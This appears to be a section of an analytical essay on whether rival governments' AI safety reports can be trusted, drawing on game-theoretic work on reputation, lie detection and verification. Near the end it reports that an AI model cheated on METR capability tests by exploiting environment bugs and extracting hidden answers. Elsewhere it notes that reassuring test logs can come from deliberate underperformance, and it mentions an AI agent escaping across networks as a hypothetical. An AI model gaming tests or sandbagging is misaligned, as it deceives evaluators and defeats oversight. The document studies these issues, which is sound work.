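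A safety report raises B's confidence less when more governments with unsafe models would lie. Suppose B thinks these governments' gains from lying are spread evenly between nothing and the value of four years of cooperation, and that no lie will come out before B has to act. With *h* at 5% and *δ* at 0.9, about 22% of them would lie, and a report of safety would raise B's belief that the model is safe from 60% to 87%. With *δ* at 0.7, 91% would lie, and the report would raise that belief only to 62%.

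The deterrent also weakens after the first lie. With *h* at 5% and *δ* at 0.9, the first lie shortens cooperation by an average of 3.1 years, the second by 1.6 and the third by a little under one, because exposure of an earlier lie may end cooperation anyway. A government with an undiscovered lie therefore has less reason to be honest than one that has never lied.

The model also works only if the governments don't know which report will be the last. If they did, A would have nothing to lose by lying in that report, so B would ignore it. Because B would ignore the last report anyway, A would also have nothing to lose by lying in the second-to-last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier report, back to the first.

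### Reputations for honesty in diplomacy

Political scientists have used the same idea to explain why diplomats ever believe each other. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet over and over in different situations. In her theory, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so it has a reason to be honest now. (Her entry in MIT's *Research & Publications* warns of typographical errors in the article's mathematics and sends readers to the appendix of her later book.)

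A state that bluffs about its willingness to fight is often exposed during the crisis, when the other side refuses to back down. A state that makes a false claim about an AI model's tests may never face such a challenge, so Sartori's theory applies to safety reports only to the extent that false reports can be exposed in some other way.

The exposure rate needed to make honesty worthwhile also depends on how long the damage lasts. In the simple model, exposure ends cooperation permanently, and with *g* = *v* and *δ* = 0.9 the required rate is 11% a year. It rises to 27% if B shuns A for only five years, and to 41% if B shuns A for only three.

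Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also trace credibility to the gains a state expects from keeping an honest record, rather than to a reputation for toughness or strength. They present two versions of the argument, one in which the record belongs to the country and one in which it belongs to the individual leader.

If the record belongs to the country, a new leader inherits the damage from an exposed lie. An outgoing leader then has little reason to worry about it, unless he cares about his country's standing after he has gone. In the simple model, with *h* at 5% and *δ* at 0.9, the expected loss from a lie falls from 3.1 years of cooperation to about an eighth of a year if the leader has this year and two more in office and no interest in what follows.

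If a reputation for bluffing attaches to the leader rather than the country, citizens can restore their country's credibility by replacing him. Guisinger and Smith point out that citizens therefore have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, so he risks losing his job as well as other countries' cooperation. They expect diplomacy to work better where leaders are accountable at home.

The argument is weakest for the United States and China, the two governments now setting up an AI channel. The American constitution bars Trump from another term, though his party could still lose votes over a lie. Xi doesn't face voters. Neither version of the argument neatly fits a safety report written by officials, who may stay in post under several leaders. Those officials might care more about the record than the leader does, but they don't necessarily decide what the report says.

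International lawyers also struggle to work out how much a state loses from a bad reputation. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, writes that scholars who explain compliance by self-interest usually count the future treaties from which other states exclude a violator. He observes that if this were the whole loss, international law might seem powerless where security is at stake, and he looks for a further loss in the way a violation draws other states' attention to a threat. A false AI safety report, once exposed, could have a similar effect. B might tighten its chip export controls or speed up its own programme. A would then lose more than the channel, so its loss in the simple model would be larger than *v*, but only if B wasn't going to take those steps anyway.

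### What an honest record on small matters is worth

In the simple model, B knows what A wants. More realistically, B is unsure whether A is a partner or an adversary and tries to work it out from A's past reports. Sobel (1985) studies this situation in *A Theory of Credibility*. People become credible by supplying accurate and valuable information for long enough, which Sobel uses to explain how long-term arrangements can survive without binding contracts. But his theory also covers when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation. As Morris (2001) describes Sobel's model in *Political Correctness*, the hostile adviser sometimes tells the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

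An example with two reports shows when a hostile government would wait to lie. In each round, A reports whether a model is dangerous (0) or safe (1), which are equally likely, and B picks a number from 0 to 1 as its estimate. B loses the square of its error multiplied by the importance of the decision. A always tells the truth if it is friendly, and gains whatever B loses if it is hostile. B starts out 75% sure that A is friendly, and learns of any lie in the first report before the second.

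Suppose the first decision has an importance of 1 and B expects even a hostile A to be truthful about it. B then believes the first report completely, so A would gain the full 1 by lying. But the lie would reveal that A is hostile, so B would ignore the second report and choose one half, and A would gain only a quarter of the second decision's importance. If A tells the truth first, B's trust stays at 75%, and A can gain 0.75², or about 56%, of the second decision's importance by lying in the second report. A hostile A therefore does better by telling the truth in the first round if the second decision is more than 3.2 times as important as the first.

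In that case B learns nothing from an honest first report. A friend and an enemy would both have sent it, so B's trust stays at 75% until the report on which an enemy would lie. B learns more if the two decisions are equally important. A hostile A would then lie in the first report about 77% of the time, so an honest first report would raise B's trust to about 93%.

Years of accurate notices about minor cyber incidents might be weak evidence for a claim that could persuade B to delay its own programme. B learns more when A reports honestly despite having a reason to lie, such as when A admits something it expects will lead to new export controls.

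A modest chance of exposure makes the record weaker still, because a report then counts as "honest" if nobody has found a lie in it yet. If one lie in five comes out before the next report, one report with no exposed lie can raise B's trust from 75% to at most 79%. Ten such reports could raise it to as much as 97% if a hostile government would have lied in all of them, but would leave it at 75% if that government would have told the truth each time.

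B can learn something from a long series of reports even if the truth never comes out. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, start by observing that people eventually discount an expert who praises everything, since not everything can be good. In their main example, two states are equally likely, and the sender always prefers the same one of the receiver's two actions. The receiver divides the rounds into blocks and lets the sender announce each state in half of each block's rounds. Once the sender has used up its allowance for one announcement, the receiver stops listening until the next block. If both sides are patient enough, the sender reports truthfully most of the time.

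If B thinks that 60% of A's models are safe, it could treat A's reports in the same way and grow suspicious when A claims safety for ten models in a row. This works without spies or defectors, but B must know the true proportion roughly and A must report on many models. It also depends on what A wants. The sender in the example gains more from its favourite action when that action is right for the receiver, so it prefers to use its limited number of claims on true cases. A government that gained most from falsely reassuring its rival about its dangerous models would use its claims on those models instead.

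### When a good reputation requires a false report

Sobel assumes that a friendly sender tells the truth. Morris drops that assumption and finds that concern for reputation can make an honest adviser lie.

In Morris's model, a decision maker consults an adviser who has imperfect information about whether the right answer is 0 or 1. The adviser is either good, and wants what the decision maker wants, or biased, and always wants a higher action. After the decision, the truth comes out and the decision maker revises his opinion of the adviser, who then advises him on a new question. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and discount what she says about everything else.

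For AI safety reports, 1 can mean that a model is safe, and the biased government is one that always wants its rival to relax. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is well-meaning, A's tests are right three quarters of the time, and a biased government would always report safety. If A reports that its model is safe and turns out to be right, B's trust in A falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased government would have been even more likely to report safety. If A turns out to be wrong, B's trust falls to 20%. A report of danger raises B's trust to 100%, whether or not the danger was real, because a biased government would never report danger.

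A well-meaning government with a safe model therefore loses credibility by saying so. It may report a danger that it doesn't believe in, and accept that B will keep some needless precautions, so that B will listen to it later. With these numbers, if a biased government cares equally about both reports, a well-meaning one stops being reliably truthful once the later report matters to it about twelve times as much as the present one. Morris proves that if the later report is important enough, the decision maker learns nothing from the first.

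More patience does not always mean more honesty. In Sobel's model, a long future can keep a biased adviser honest on small matters, but in Morris's it can also make a good adviser's reports on those matters less informative. Morris extends the model to an endless series of reports and finds cases in which no informative equilibrium exists, even when the good adviser is extremely patient and the biased one is extremely impatient.

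In Morris's model, reputation also has benefits: it sometimes leads a biased adviser to admit an unwelcome fact, and it helps the decision maker learn whether an adviser is biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the model's parameters. In one of Morris's examples, the biased adviser is most truthful when her reputation is middling. When it is very high or very low, a single report can't change it much, and she lies most of the time. A government that its rival already deeply distrusts is in the same position as an adviser with a very low reputation.

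A government seems unlikely to invent failed tests to look trustworthy, because admitting to failures might hurt it at home and among its allies. It seems more likely to stay silent, or to issue a report with so many caveats that it reassures nobody. Either would still leave B worse off, because the fewer true reports of safety B receives, the fewer false ones it can tolerate. The pressure also doesn't always work in one direction. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that concern for reputation can sometimes push unbiased experts towards the unwelcome statement instead.

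Morris's result depends on the adviser's information being noisy and impossible to prove. If she could later prove what she had observed, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. A government would nearly meet that condition if it kept authentic test logs and opened them to its rival after a few years, when the model was obsolete and the details less sensitive. The rival could then tell a careful government that was misled by its tests from one that ignored them, and a true report of safety would no longer count against the government that made it. This works only if the logs are unaltered, so the rival would still have to trust the government that made them.

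### A punishment that hurts both sides

The threat to stop listening is also weak because, if the channel has been useful, carrying it out would deprive B of true warnings along with false ones. So if A lies, apologizes and suggests starting again, B may well agree.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, examine which arrangements hold up once both sides can foresee that conversation. They start with the strategy in the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The sender tells the truth, and after one lie the receiver ignores the sender for ever. In ordinary game theory this works if both are patient, because neither can gain by departing from it alone. But after a lie, both would prefer to go back to how things were. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore rule out any arrangement that can lead to a point where both sides would do better by switching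 to another part of it.

In their simplest example, a salesperson knows whether a product is good, and one third of products are. The customer scores 1 for a correct decision, and the salesperson scores 1 for every sale. If she is honest and he believes her, he averages 1 and she averages one third. If he punishes her for lying by ignoring what she says, he never buys, so he averages two thirds and she gets nothing. The punishment leaves both worse off, and a salesperson who expects him to relent has little to fear from lying.

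Arrangements that pass the test and waste nothing give the customer a payoff of less than 5/6. Near that limit, the salesperson tells the truth and the customer acts on it about three quarters of the time. The rest of the time, he buys regardless of what she says. If she lies, he moves to a harsher routine in which he follows her advice about half the time and otherwise refuses to buy, while she goes back to telling the truth. The customer does no worse under this routine than before, so he has no reason to end it early. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that under fairly general conditions the receiver can never get close to the payoff of a fully honest relationship, and has to give the sender a share of the benefit.

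This would mean B sometimes relaxing a precaution even though A has admitted that its model is unsafe. A security ministry would struggle to defend that. It could more easily reward candour by, for example, helping to fix the fault or easing a trade restriction, much as people in the audit models earn a reward when a check confirms their honesty. B would punish A by giving it less in return for its reports, but would keep the dialogue open and go on receiving them.

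Kivinen and Kuzmics chose assumptions that favour honesty, especially that the truth comes out after every round. If the chance of exposure were modest, the threat of losing cooperation would have to be stronger to deter lying, and renegotiation makes it weaker. In the simple model with *g* = *v* and *δ* = 0.9, a government that expects its rival to resume cooperation after one year will lie even if exposure is certain, because the gain from lying is worth a full year's cooperation and the loss is worth only 0.9 of a year's.

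Sobel's theory supplies a partial answer. Under the proverb's strategy, B stops listening only because it said it would, so it can change its mind. In Sobel's model, B has learned that A is hostile, so even if the two governments agreed to restart the dialogue, B would still not believe the reports. Kivinen and Kuzmics leave out this kind of learning, since in their model only the facts of the current case are hidden from the receiver.

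How much protection this gives depends on what B thought of A beforehand. If B saw A as a partner, one exposed lie could change its view for years. But American and Chinese officials already tend to assume the worst of each other, so honesty between them would have to depend mostly on the threat that both have reason to abandon.

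## The case that unverified reports remain cheap talk

If State B will not carry out its threat to stop cooperating, State A may lose nothing from exposure beyond the gain it hoped for, so an unsafe government might as well claim to be safe. Sceptics add that a government can choose how often to lie if it knows its chance of exposure, so better detection may change State A's behaviour without benefiting State B.

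### More detection, more lies

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a sender that can bind itself to a reporting policy before it learns the facts. In the running example, A would commit to how often it will claim its model is safe when the model is safe, and how often when it is unsafe. B knows the policy and, as before, discovers a false claim in time with probability *q*. A always wants B to relax its precautions, and getting caught hurts A only because B then keeps them.

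Suppose that B cannot detect lies, and that A's model is safe in 60 of 100 cases and unsafe in the other 40. A does best by reporting every safe model as safe and adding as many false claims as B will tolerate. Since B relaxes when it is 90% confident that a model is safe, A can add about 6.7 false claims to the 60 true ones. It admits the problem in the remaining 33 or so cases.

B is right to be 90% confident in these reports, but it gains nothing from them. Its 90% requirement means that relaxing by mistake is nine times as bad as keeping a needless precaution. If B ignored the reports, it would keep 60 needless precautions. If it acts on them, it keeps none but relaxes by mistake in 6.7 cases, which is as bad as keeping 60 needless precautions.

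If B detects one lie in five and A keeps its old policy, an unexposed claim of safety is 92% likely to be true, which is more than B needs. A can therefore lie more often and still meet B's threshold. The table shows A's best policy as detection improves.

| Chance of early exposure (*q*) | Unsafe developers that claim safety | Lies per 100 cases | Exposed lies | Unexposed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
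| 0% | 17% | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 21% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 33% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 83% | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| 83.3% | 100% | 40 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

B catches more and more lies, but the same number gets past it, so its losses stay where they were. This ends only when every unsafe developer is lying and A has no more lies to add. Min and Ederer show that the receiver gains nothing until *q* exceeds

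(*t* − *μ*)/(*t*(1 − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the receiver's belief before the report and *t* is the belief it needs in order to act. With 60% and 90%, the threshold is 83%, the same figure that the belief formula gave for a world in which every unsafe developer lies. In the paper's own example, *μ* is one third and *t* is one half, and the threshold is 50%. A receiver that begins at 85% and needs 90% gains once detection passes 37%, but one that begins at 30% has to wait until 95%.

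Min and Ederer conclude that the receiver should pay for better detection only if the improvement takes detection past the threshold. In the running example, B would be no safer if its intelligence service doubled its chance of catching a false report from 20% to 40%, even though the service would have many more successes to show its ministers.

Above the threshold, B gains. At a *q* of 90%, its losses fall from the equivalent of 60 needless precautions to about 38. A also begins to lie about its safe models, reporting about 40% of them as unsafe. A benefits because B relaxes if it discovers that an admission of danger was false. B also relaxes if it discovers nothing after such an admission, because at this *q* governments with unsafe models almost never admit it. No government is likely to try this, and B's detection is unlikely to be good enough to make it worthwhile.

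Min and Ederer mention Donald Trump's first term as a real case of lying that increased with detection, since his rate of false claims rose while fact-checkers and the media were paying more attention. This is weak evidence, because the rise in false claims may itself have led to more fact-checking. Nyhan and Reifler's randomized warning letters are better evidence, and they suggest that the threat of detection reduces lying. But the legislators who received them had voters to fear, while A's only concern in this model is that B won't believe it.

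### Statements that exposure cannot touch

B could at least aim for an 83% chance of exposure. But Min and Ederer find that when there are more than two possible states of the world, detection doesn't change either side's payoff, even if it catches every lie.

This is possible because B learns from exposure only that a claim was false. Suppose a model can be safe, faulty or dangerous. A could adopt a policy of calling its safe models, and a few of its dangerous ones, "faulty". B, knowing the policy, would take "faulty" to mean "probably safe". All these reports are false, so B is as likely to expose one about a safe model as one about a dangerous model. When it does, it learns only that the model isn't faulty, which it already knew from the policy.

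States are unlikely to communicate like this, and many real exposures would break the code. A stolen test log shows what the model can do, not just that a sentence about it was wrong. Min and Ederer also consider detection that reveals the true state of the world with a fixed probability, whether or not the sender lied. The sender then reports as it would with no detection. It can't safely lie more, because B no longer takes a lack of exposure as a sign that the report is true. In the running example, a 20% chance of such a leak would cut B's losses from 60 to 48. So when a government follows a fixed policy, a leak that can confirm honest reports as well as refute false ones helps B more than one that can only refute false ones.

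A can avoid detection more simply by using vague language. Suppose A can make a statement that is true of both safe and unsafe models, such as "our model has completed its tests". It can say this about all its safe models and one sixth of its unsafe ones, and admit the problem with the rest. After hearing the statement, B will be 90% confident that the model is safe. No leak can show that the statement was false, so detection has no effect, however likely it is.

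Some changes to the model do hurt A, the sender. If detection sometimes flags true reports by mistake, A persuades B less often, because B keeps its precautions after some honest claims. But Min and Ederer show that B still gains nothing as long as false alarms are rare and detection is below the threshold. They also let the receiver choose from several actions, as B could if it dropped its precautions one at a time. Weak detection is still useless if B would otherwise keep every precaution or none, but if B's starting belief is in a certain middle range, even a small chance of exposure leaves A worse off.

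### What it takes to bind a government

All these results assume that A sticks to its policy after seeing its test results, which is a strong assumption. When *q* is 20%, the best policy is for A to admit danger in about four out of five unsafe cases. But when A has an unsafe model, it would rather claim that the model is safe. If B expects A to abandon the policy, B won't believe the claim.

Min and Ederer therefore also study a sender whose policy binds it only some of the time. When the policy doesn't bind, an unsafe developer always claims safety. With a *q* of 20%, B can tolerate lies from 21% of unsafe developers, so A can still cancel out the benefit of detection if its policy binds at least 79% of the time. In general the policy has to bind with a probability of at least

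(threshold − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

This is 67% when *q* is 50% and 17% when *q* is 80%. Better detection lets a less reliable government mislead its rival, because exposure removes some of the lies that would otherwise make its reports unbelievable.

A government less reliable than this cannot persuade B that its system is safe, even if its claim has not been exposed as false. The formal model then has a strange solution in which a developer with a safe AI system calls it unsafe and hopes that B will discover the truth. In that case, both sides benefit from better detection. If developers with safe systems instead report that they are safe, which is more plausible, B keeps its precautions after every report.

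Better detection can harm the receiver. In the paper's example, with a policy that binds one third of the time, the receiver's payoff rises until detection reaches 25%. At that point an unexposed report becomes just believable enough to act on, the sender exploits this, and the receiver's gain disappears. The gain doesn't return until detection passes 50%.

Min and Ederer also show that, at any given level of detection, a more binding policy never makes the receiver better off, although a government bound by rules is usually thought safer to deal with. A could bind itself by publishing a testing standard before a model exists and requiring its officials to report whatever the test shows. If A set the pass mark so that one unsafe model in five would pass, B could gain nothing from the reports even if every official followed the rules. Washington and Beijing intend to compare testing methods,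 which could help B notice such a pass mark. But in Min and Ederer's model, B already knows exactly how lenient the policy is and still gains nothing, because A makes the policy only just strict enough to persuade B.

### A sender without a policy

Most reports between governments are probably closer to the opposite assumption, in which the sender sees the results and then says whatever suits it. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas analyze this case in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018). In their model, the sender again wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible regardless of the truth, and the receiver detects lies with a fixed probability. Min and Ederer note that better detection reduces lying in this setting.

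In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), who lies depends on two cut-offs, described here on the same 0-to-1 safety scale as Balbuzanov's model. Developers below the lower cut-off lie and claim a number above the upper one, while everyone else tells the truth. B can fully believe claims between the cut-offs, since no liar makes them. It treats every unexposed claim above the upper cut-off as if the true number were at that cut-off, because some of those claims come from developers below the lower one.

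Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely and B loses the square of its error. The lower cut-off is then 2(1 − *q*)/(4 − 3*q*) and the upper one is (2 − *q*)/(4 − 3*q*).

| Chance of early exposure (*q*) | Developers that lie | Developers whose exact number B learns from their reports | Reduction in B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 47% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
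| 80% | 25% | 50% | 69% |

If the chance of exposure is 20%, a developer at 0.3 gets an action of 0.3 by telling the truth. If it claims 0.8 instead, it has an 80% chance of getting 0.53. If B catches the lie, B learns only that the developer is in the group that lies, and responds with that group's average, 0.24. Lying gets the developer 0.47 on average, which is more than 0.3, so it lies. A developer at 0.5 tells the truth, because an exposed lie would make it look like one of the worst.

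Unlike in Min and Ederer's main model, B benefits from weak detection here, but only slightly. A one in five chance of exposure stops only 3% of developers from lying and removes less than a tenth of B's loss. The safest-sounding reports are still the least believable, since B reads a claim of 1.0 as 0.53. The deterrent also depends on developers in the middle, who have something to lose by looking like the worst, so exposure deters nobody if models are only safe or unsafe.

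Dziuda and Salas make assumptions about what the receiver concludes from a claim that no sender makes in equilibrium. Min and Ederer point out that without such assumptions, cheap talk with lie detection has many equilibria, which makes it hard to say what better detection would do.

### If nobody lied, nobody would check

So far we have taken *q* as given, but it depends partly on whether B chooses to use scarce analysts and sources on a particular report. In Shaver's (2025) *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, the receiver decides whether to check a message after hearing it. The sender doesn't know how many resources a check would take, and the check shows only whether the message is true.

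Some lying must then remain, because B cannot commit to checking and would stop if it believed that A was always honest. In Shaver's equilibrium, developers above a certain level of safety tell the truth, and those below it imitate them. Apart from one borderline case, liars also make every claim that truthful developers make, and B checks each of these claims some of the time.

Shaver's example has three equally likely types, which could stand for dangerous, middling and safe models. The dangerous type always lies. The middling type tells the truth if it is closer to the safe type than to the dangerous one, or if checking is easy enough. As checking becomes almost effortless, B checks almost every report, but the dangerous type still lies, because if it stopped lying, B would stop checking. As checking becomes very burdensome, B rarely checks and the reports become ordinary cheap talk.

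This also weakens the optimists' argument that a large enough penalty makes up for a small chance of exposure. In the running example, suppose A does suffer a penalty when B exposes a lie. Let B's loss be 1 from a needless precaution and 0.45 from a check that always catches a lie. If only 1% of safety claims were false, B would expect to lose just 0.09 by relaxing without a check, so it wouldn't check and more unsafe developers would lie. Lying levels off when 5% of safety claims are false, because B then expects to lose 0.45 whether it checks or relaxes without checking. At that point, about 8% of unsafe developers lie. Doubling the penalty doesn't change this share, because B responds by checking less often.

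B could still relax with 95% confidence if the rate of lying were 8%, so the remaining lies don't make the reports useless. But the number of lies depends on how much B must spend to check, and investigating a rival's unreleased AI model is expensive. Leaks and accidents avoid this problem because they can expose a lie without B deciding to investigate. Shaver notes that in Dziuda and Salas's model, some claims can stay honest because B might discover a false claim even when it expects none.

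Sadakane and Tam find a somewhat different pattern when the sender knows the cost of checking. If all levels of safety are equally likely, the best equilibrium for B has three groups. Developers with very safe models make precise, true claims, and developers with very dangerous models imitate them. B checks these claims at random. Developers in the middle make a vague but true statement, which B never checks because their models differ too little in safety to justify the cost. A government that says only that its model "meets our standards" might therefore have a moderately safe model.

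In this equilibrium, what B learns from its checks is worth exactly what they cost. B therefore gains only from deterrence, because the middle group stays honest for fear of looking like the worst. In Shaver's model, B can skip checks that turn out to be expensive, so it also gains from the information itself. Deterrence can even make a check more informative. For example, if only the dangerous type lies, B knows that a false claim of safety came from that type.

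Sadakane and Tam find that this arrangement works only if checks are cheap enough and the receiver doesn't start out too trusting. If B already thinks highly of A's models, few of the reassuring claims will be false, so checking them isn't worthwhile. Distrust therefore makes it harder for a report to raise B's confidence to 90%, but it can also keep B checking.

They also find that, if both kinds of check cost the same, the receiver does better with one that shows only whether a claim is false than with one that reveals the true number. When the true number is revealed, an exposed liar gets the same response as if it had been honest, so it loses nothing by exaggerating. This ranking may not hold when exposure costs B nothing. If all numbers are equally likely and a leak has a 20% chance of revealing the true one, B's average loss would fall by 20% even if every developer exaggerated. In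 the Dziuda and Salas example, a 20% chance of learning only that a claim was false reduced the loss by 9%.

### Where sceptics and optimists part

The sceptical models mostly assume that A suffers no direct penalty for being caught. Min and Ederer acknowledge this omission and say that dropping the assumption would introduce a trade-off that largely works against their result. Suppose that exposure always comes before B acts, and that A then loses nine times what a successful lie would gain. A lie is worth telling only if the chance of exposure, *q*, is below 10%, the same *G*/(*G* + *L*) as before. At 9%, A tells as many lies as B will tolerate, about 18% of unsafe developers lie, and B gains nothing. At 11%, A stops lying. The same model can therefore produce either the sceptics' or the optimists' result with slightly different numbers, provided that somebody imposes the penalty.

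A very large penalty for false reports might also keep governments from reporting at all. *Truth and Deception* (2026) observes that a sender facing unlimited losses would probably refuse to communicate if it could, and no government has to tell a rival anything about its models' tests. The same paper finds that a sender with more precise information benefits from a heavier penalty for lying. A government that trusts its own tests might therefore welcome a penalty that would lead a less certain government to stay silent.

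Shared interests also matter. Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas, Shaver, and Sadakane and Tam all assume that the sender wants the same thing whether the news is good or bad. Balbuzanov's fully truthful equilibria require some overlap between the two sides' interests. That overlap may depend on the subject of the report. If A fears that one of its AI agents will escape and spread through networks in both countries, it may lose more from B being unprepared than it could gain from B's false confidence. It would then tell the truth even with no chance of exposure. If A wants to hide a model that can attack B's networks, it has no such reason to be honest.

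The sceptics' strongest claim is that B gains nothing from weak detection. This assumes that a government can commit to a partly dishonest policy and follow it with great discipline. Governments that change their minds with each set of test results are more like Dziuda and Salas's sender. The more modest claim, that weak detection helps only a little when exposure carries no penalty, doesn't require commitment, so it seems safer to apply to the United States and China.

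Experiments also support the idea that senders adapt. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, players in a repeated game could later detect some kinds of lie but not others. When players could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with ones they could plausibly deny, rather than simply becoming honest.

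## The case that credibility depends on which claim is made

People who switch to deniable lies have noticed that some lies are riskier than others. An AI safety report usually contains several claims, and some are riskier to lie about than others. If a government says that a named outside laboratory tested its model in March, that laboratory can contradict it, but perhaps nobody can ever contradict a claim that the model has no dangerous abilities. On this view, a report has no single exposure probability, and State B should ask which claims an unsafe developer could make falsely without being caught.

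### What a dangerous model can pass for

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study partial verifiability, where only some false claims can be disproved. In their model, the true state of the world determines which claims the sender can make without being disproved. These claims include the truth and may include some falsehoods.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restates their three-state example, which fits AI models that are dangerous, doubtful or safe. A dangerous model can pass as doubtful but not as safe. A doubtful model can pass as safe, and a safe model can only be reported as safe. Every developer wants B to relax its precautions, but B wants to do so only for doubtful and safe models.

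If B relaxes when it hears "doubtful", developers of dangerous models will say "doubtful". B should therefore relax only when it hears "safe". Developers of doubtful models will then claim their models are safe, but developers of dangerous models can't do the same. Every report about a doubtful model will be false, but B will still make the right decision every time if it reads "safe" as "not dangerous".

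B can't separate safe models from doubtful ones this way. If B wants to relax only for safe models, the one-sixth limit in the running example applies to the share of unsafe models that are good enough to pass as safe, not to the share whose developers are willing to lie.

Green and Laffont also showed that B can restrict itself to rules designed around truthful reports, without giving up any goal it could otherwise achieve, only if the sets of claims are nested. This means that if a dangerous model can pass as doubtful, it can also pass as anything a doubtful model can. The example breaks this condition because a dangerous model can't pass as safe. That limit makes exaggeration necessary, but it also protects B, which otherwise couldn't stop dangerous models from getting the same treatment as safe ones.

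*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) argues that the condition usually holds in practice. If people can show any combination of the documents they have, anyone who can match another person's full set can also match any part of it. The condition can fail when people can't show everything, and a government that keeps most of its test results secret may be in that position.

Strausz shows that nobody has to lie if B asks for a claim and evidence separately. The developer of a doubtful model can admit the doubt and add a test result that no dangerous model could have produced. B then relaxes its precautions because of the evidence. Strausz also points out that a response every sender dislikes can discourage unwanted messages. B could announce that it will keep all its precautions after a vague assurance, which would close the loophole that vague messages open in lie-detection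 models. Like the audit models, these results assume that B sticks to its announced rule.

In practice, a false claim may or may not be caught. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) makes the chance of passing a test depend on both the test and the truth. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 models are safe, 20 are doubtful and 20 are dangerous, and that all the developers claim their models are safe. The false claim gets past B 90% of the time for a doubtful model and 30% for a dangerous one. Of the 84 claims that survive, 60 are true, so B is 71% confident that a model is safe. But B's confidence that the model isn't dangerous rises from 80% to 93%. If B caught the same number of false claims but was equally likely to catch either kind, its confidence that the model isn't dangerous would rise to only 86%.

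Ball and Kattwinkel also assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose, as a good pianist can choose to play badly. This is a problem for AI safety reports because many tests look for dangerous abilities, so the reassuring result is a low score. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, or its developer may not have tried hard to bring it out. A government with a dangerous model could therefore produce a reassuring test log without forging anything, so even an authentic log proves less than the theory of hard evidence assumes.

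### Lying about the card nobody checks

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested how people behave when a receiver can check only part of a message. In their experiment, 192 students at the University of Nottingham played 30 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, the sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and reported their numbers to the receiver. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver then saw one card and either accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned 50 pence whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned 50 pence for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender did.

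Senders reported good hands truthfully about nine times in ten, but bad hands less than one time in five. If a bad hand included a card of 7 or more, most senders told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other. They did this 79% of the time when they chose which card to show and 61% when the receiver chose. Senders who could choose almost always showed their higher card, so receivers saw a false claim less than 4% of the time, compared with 30% when receivers chose the card themselves.

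The partial check still helped. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time, while receivers were right 77% of the time when the sender chose the card and 78% when they chose it themselves. The difference between 77% and 78% could easily be chance. Receivers who chose the card could have reached 85% by checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true, was at least 7, and belonged to a hand that the sender said was good. They checked the higher claim only about two thirds of the time. B might similarly do best to investigate A's most reassuring claims first.

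Letting senders choose the evidence didn't hurt receivers on average, but a government has many more than two test results to choose from. The chance that at least one card is 7 or higher is 56% with two cards and 98% with ten, so a receiver would learn almost nothing from seeing the best of ten. The check in the experiment was also certain and immediate, while B may wait years for a leak that never comes. And because the pairs kept changing, senders couldn't build a reputation with any one receiver.

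### Which safety claims leave traces

The table applies this reasoning to five claims a government might make about its AI models. The ranking is a judgement about what evidence each lie would leave, because nobody has measured how often false claims of each kind are exposed.

| Claim | What could expose it | What the government could still say | Chance of exposure as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran this named test on this version" | Missing logs, staff who know that no test took place, a denial by a named outside tester | Very little | Highest |
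| "The model scored below the threshold" | The original log, or a new test of a released or leaked model | The new test used different prompts or scoring | Fairly high |
| "We had no serious incident" | Victims and investigators abroad, internal incident records | We didn't know, or it wasn't serious | High if it harmed outsiders, otherwise low |
| "Our safeguards were active" | System settings, insiders, misuse that the safeguards should have blocked | They were on but they failed | Fairly low |
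| "The model has no dangerous capability" | An accident, or someone demonstrating the capability | Nobody knew, or later tools made it possible | Lowest |

This order is bad for B because B mainly wants to know whether the model has a dangerous capability, and that is the safest thing to lie about. Knowing that a test took place is much less useful unless B also knows the result and how good the test was.

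A government can exploit these differences within a single report. Suppose a false test score has a 25% chance of exposure and a false denial of a dangerous capability has a 5% chance. If a 10% risk is enough to deter the government, it will report the score honestly but may still lie about the capability. B can make this harder by asking for claims that constrain each other. A government that has truthfully reported an alarming score can't easily deny the capability the score measures.

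### Wrong without lying

A government can also believe a safety claim that turns out to be false. Even experienced evaluators can struggle to say how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

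The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

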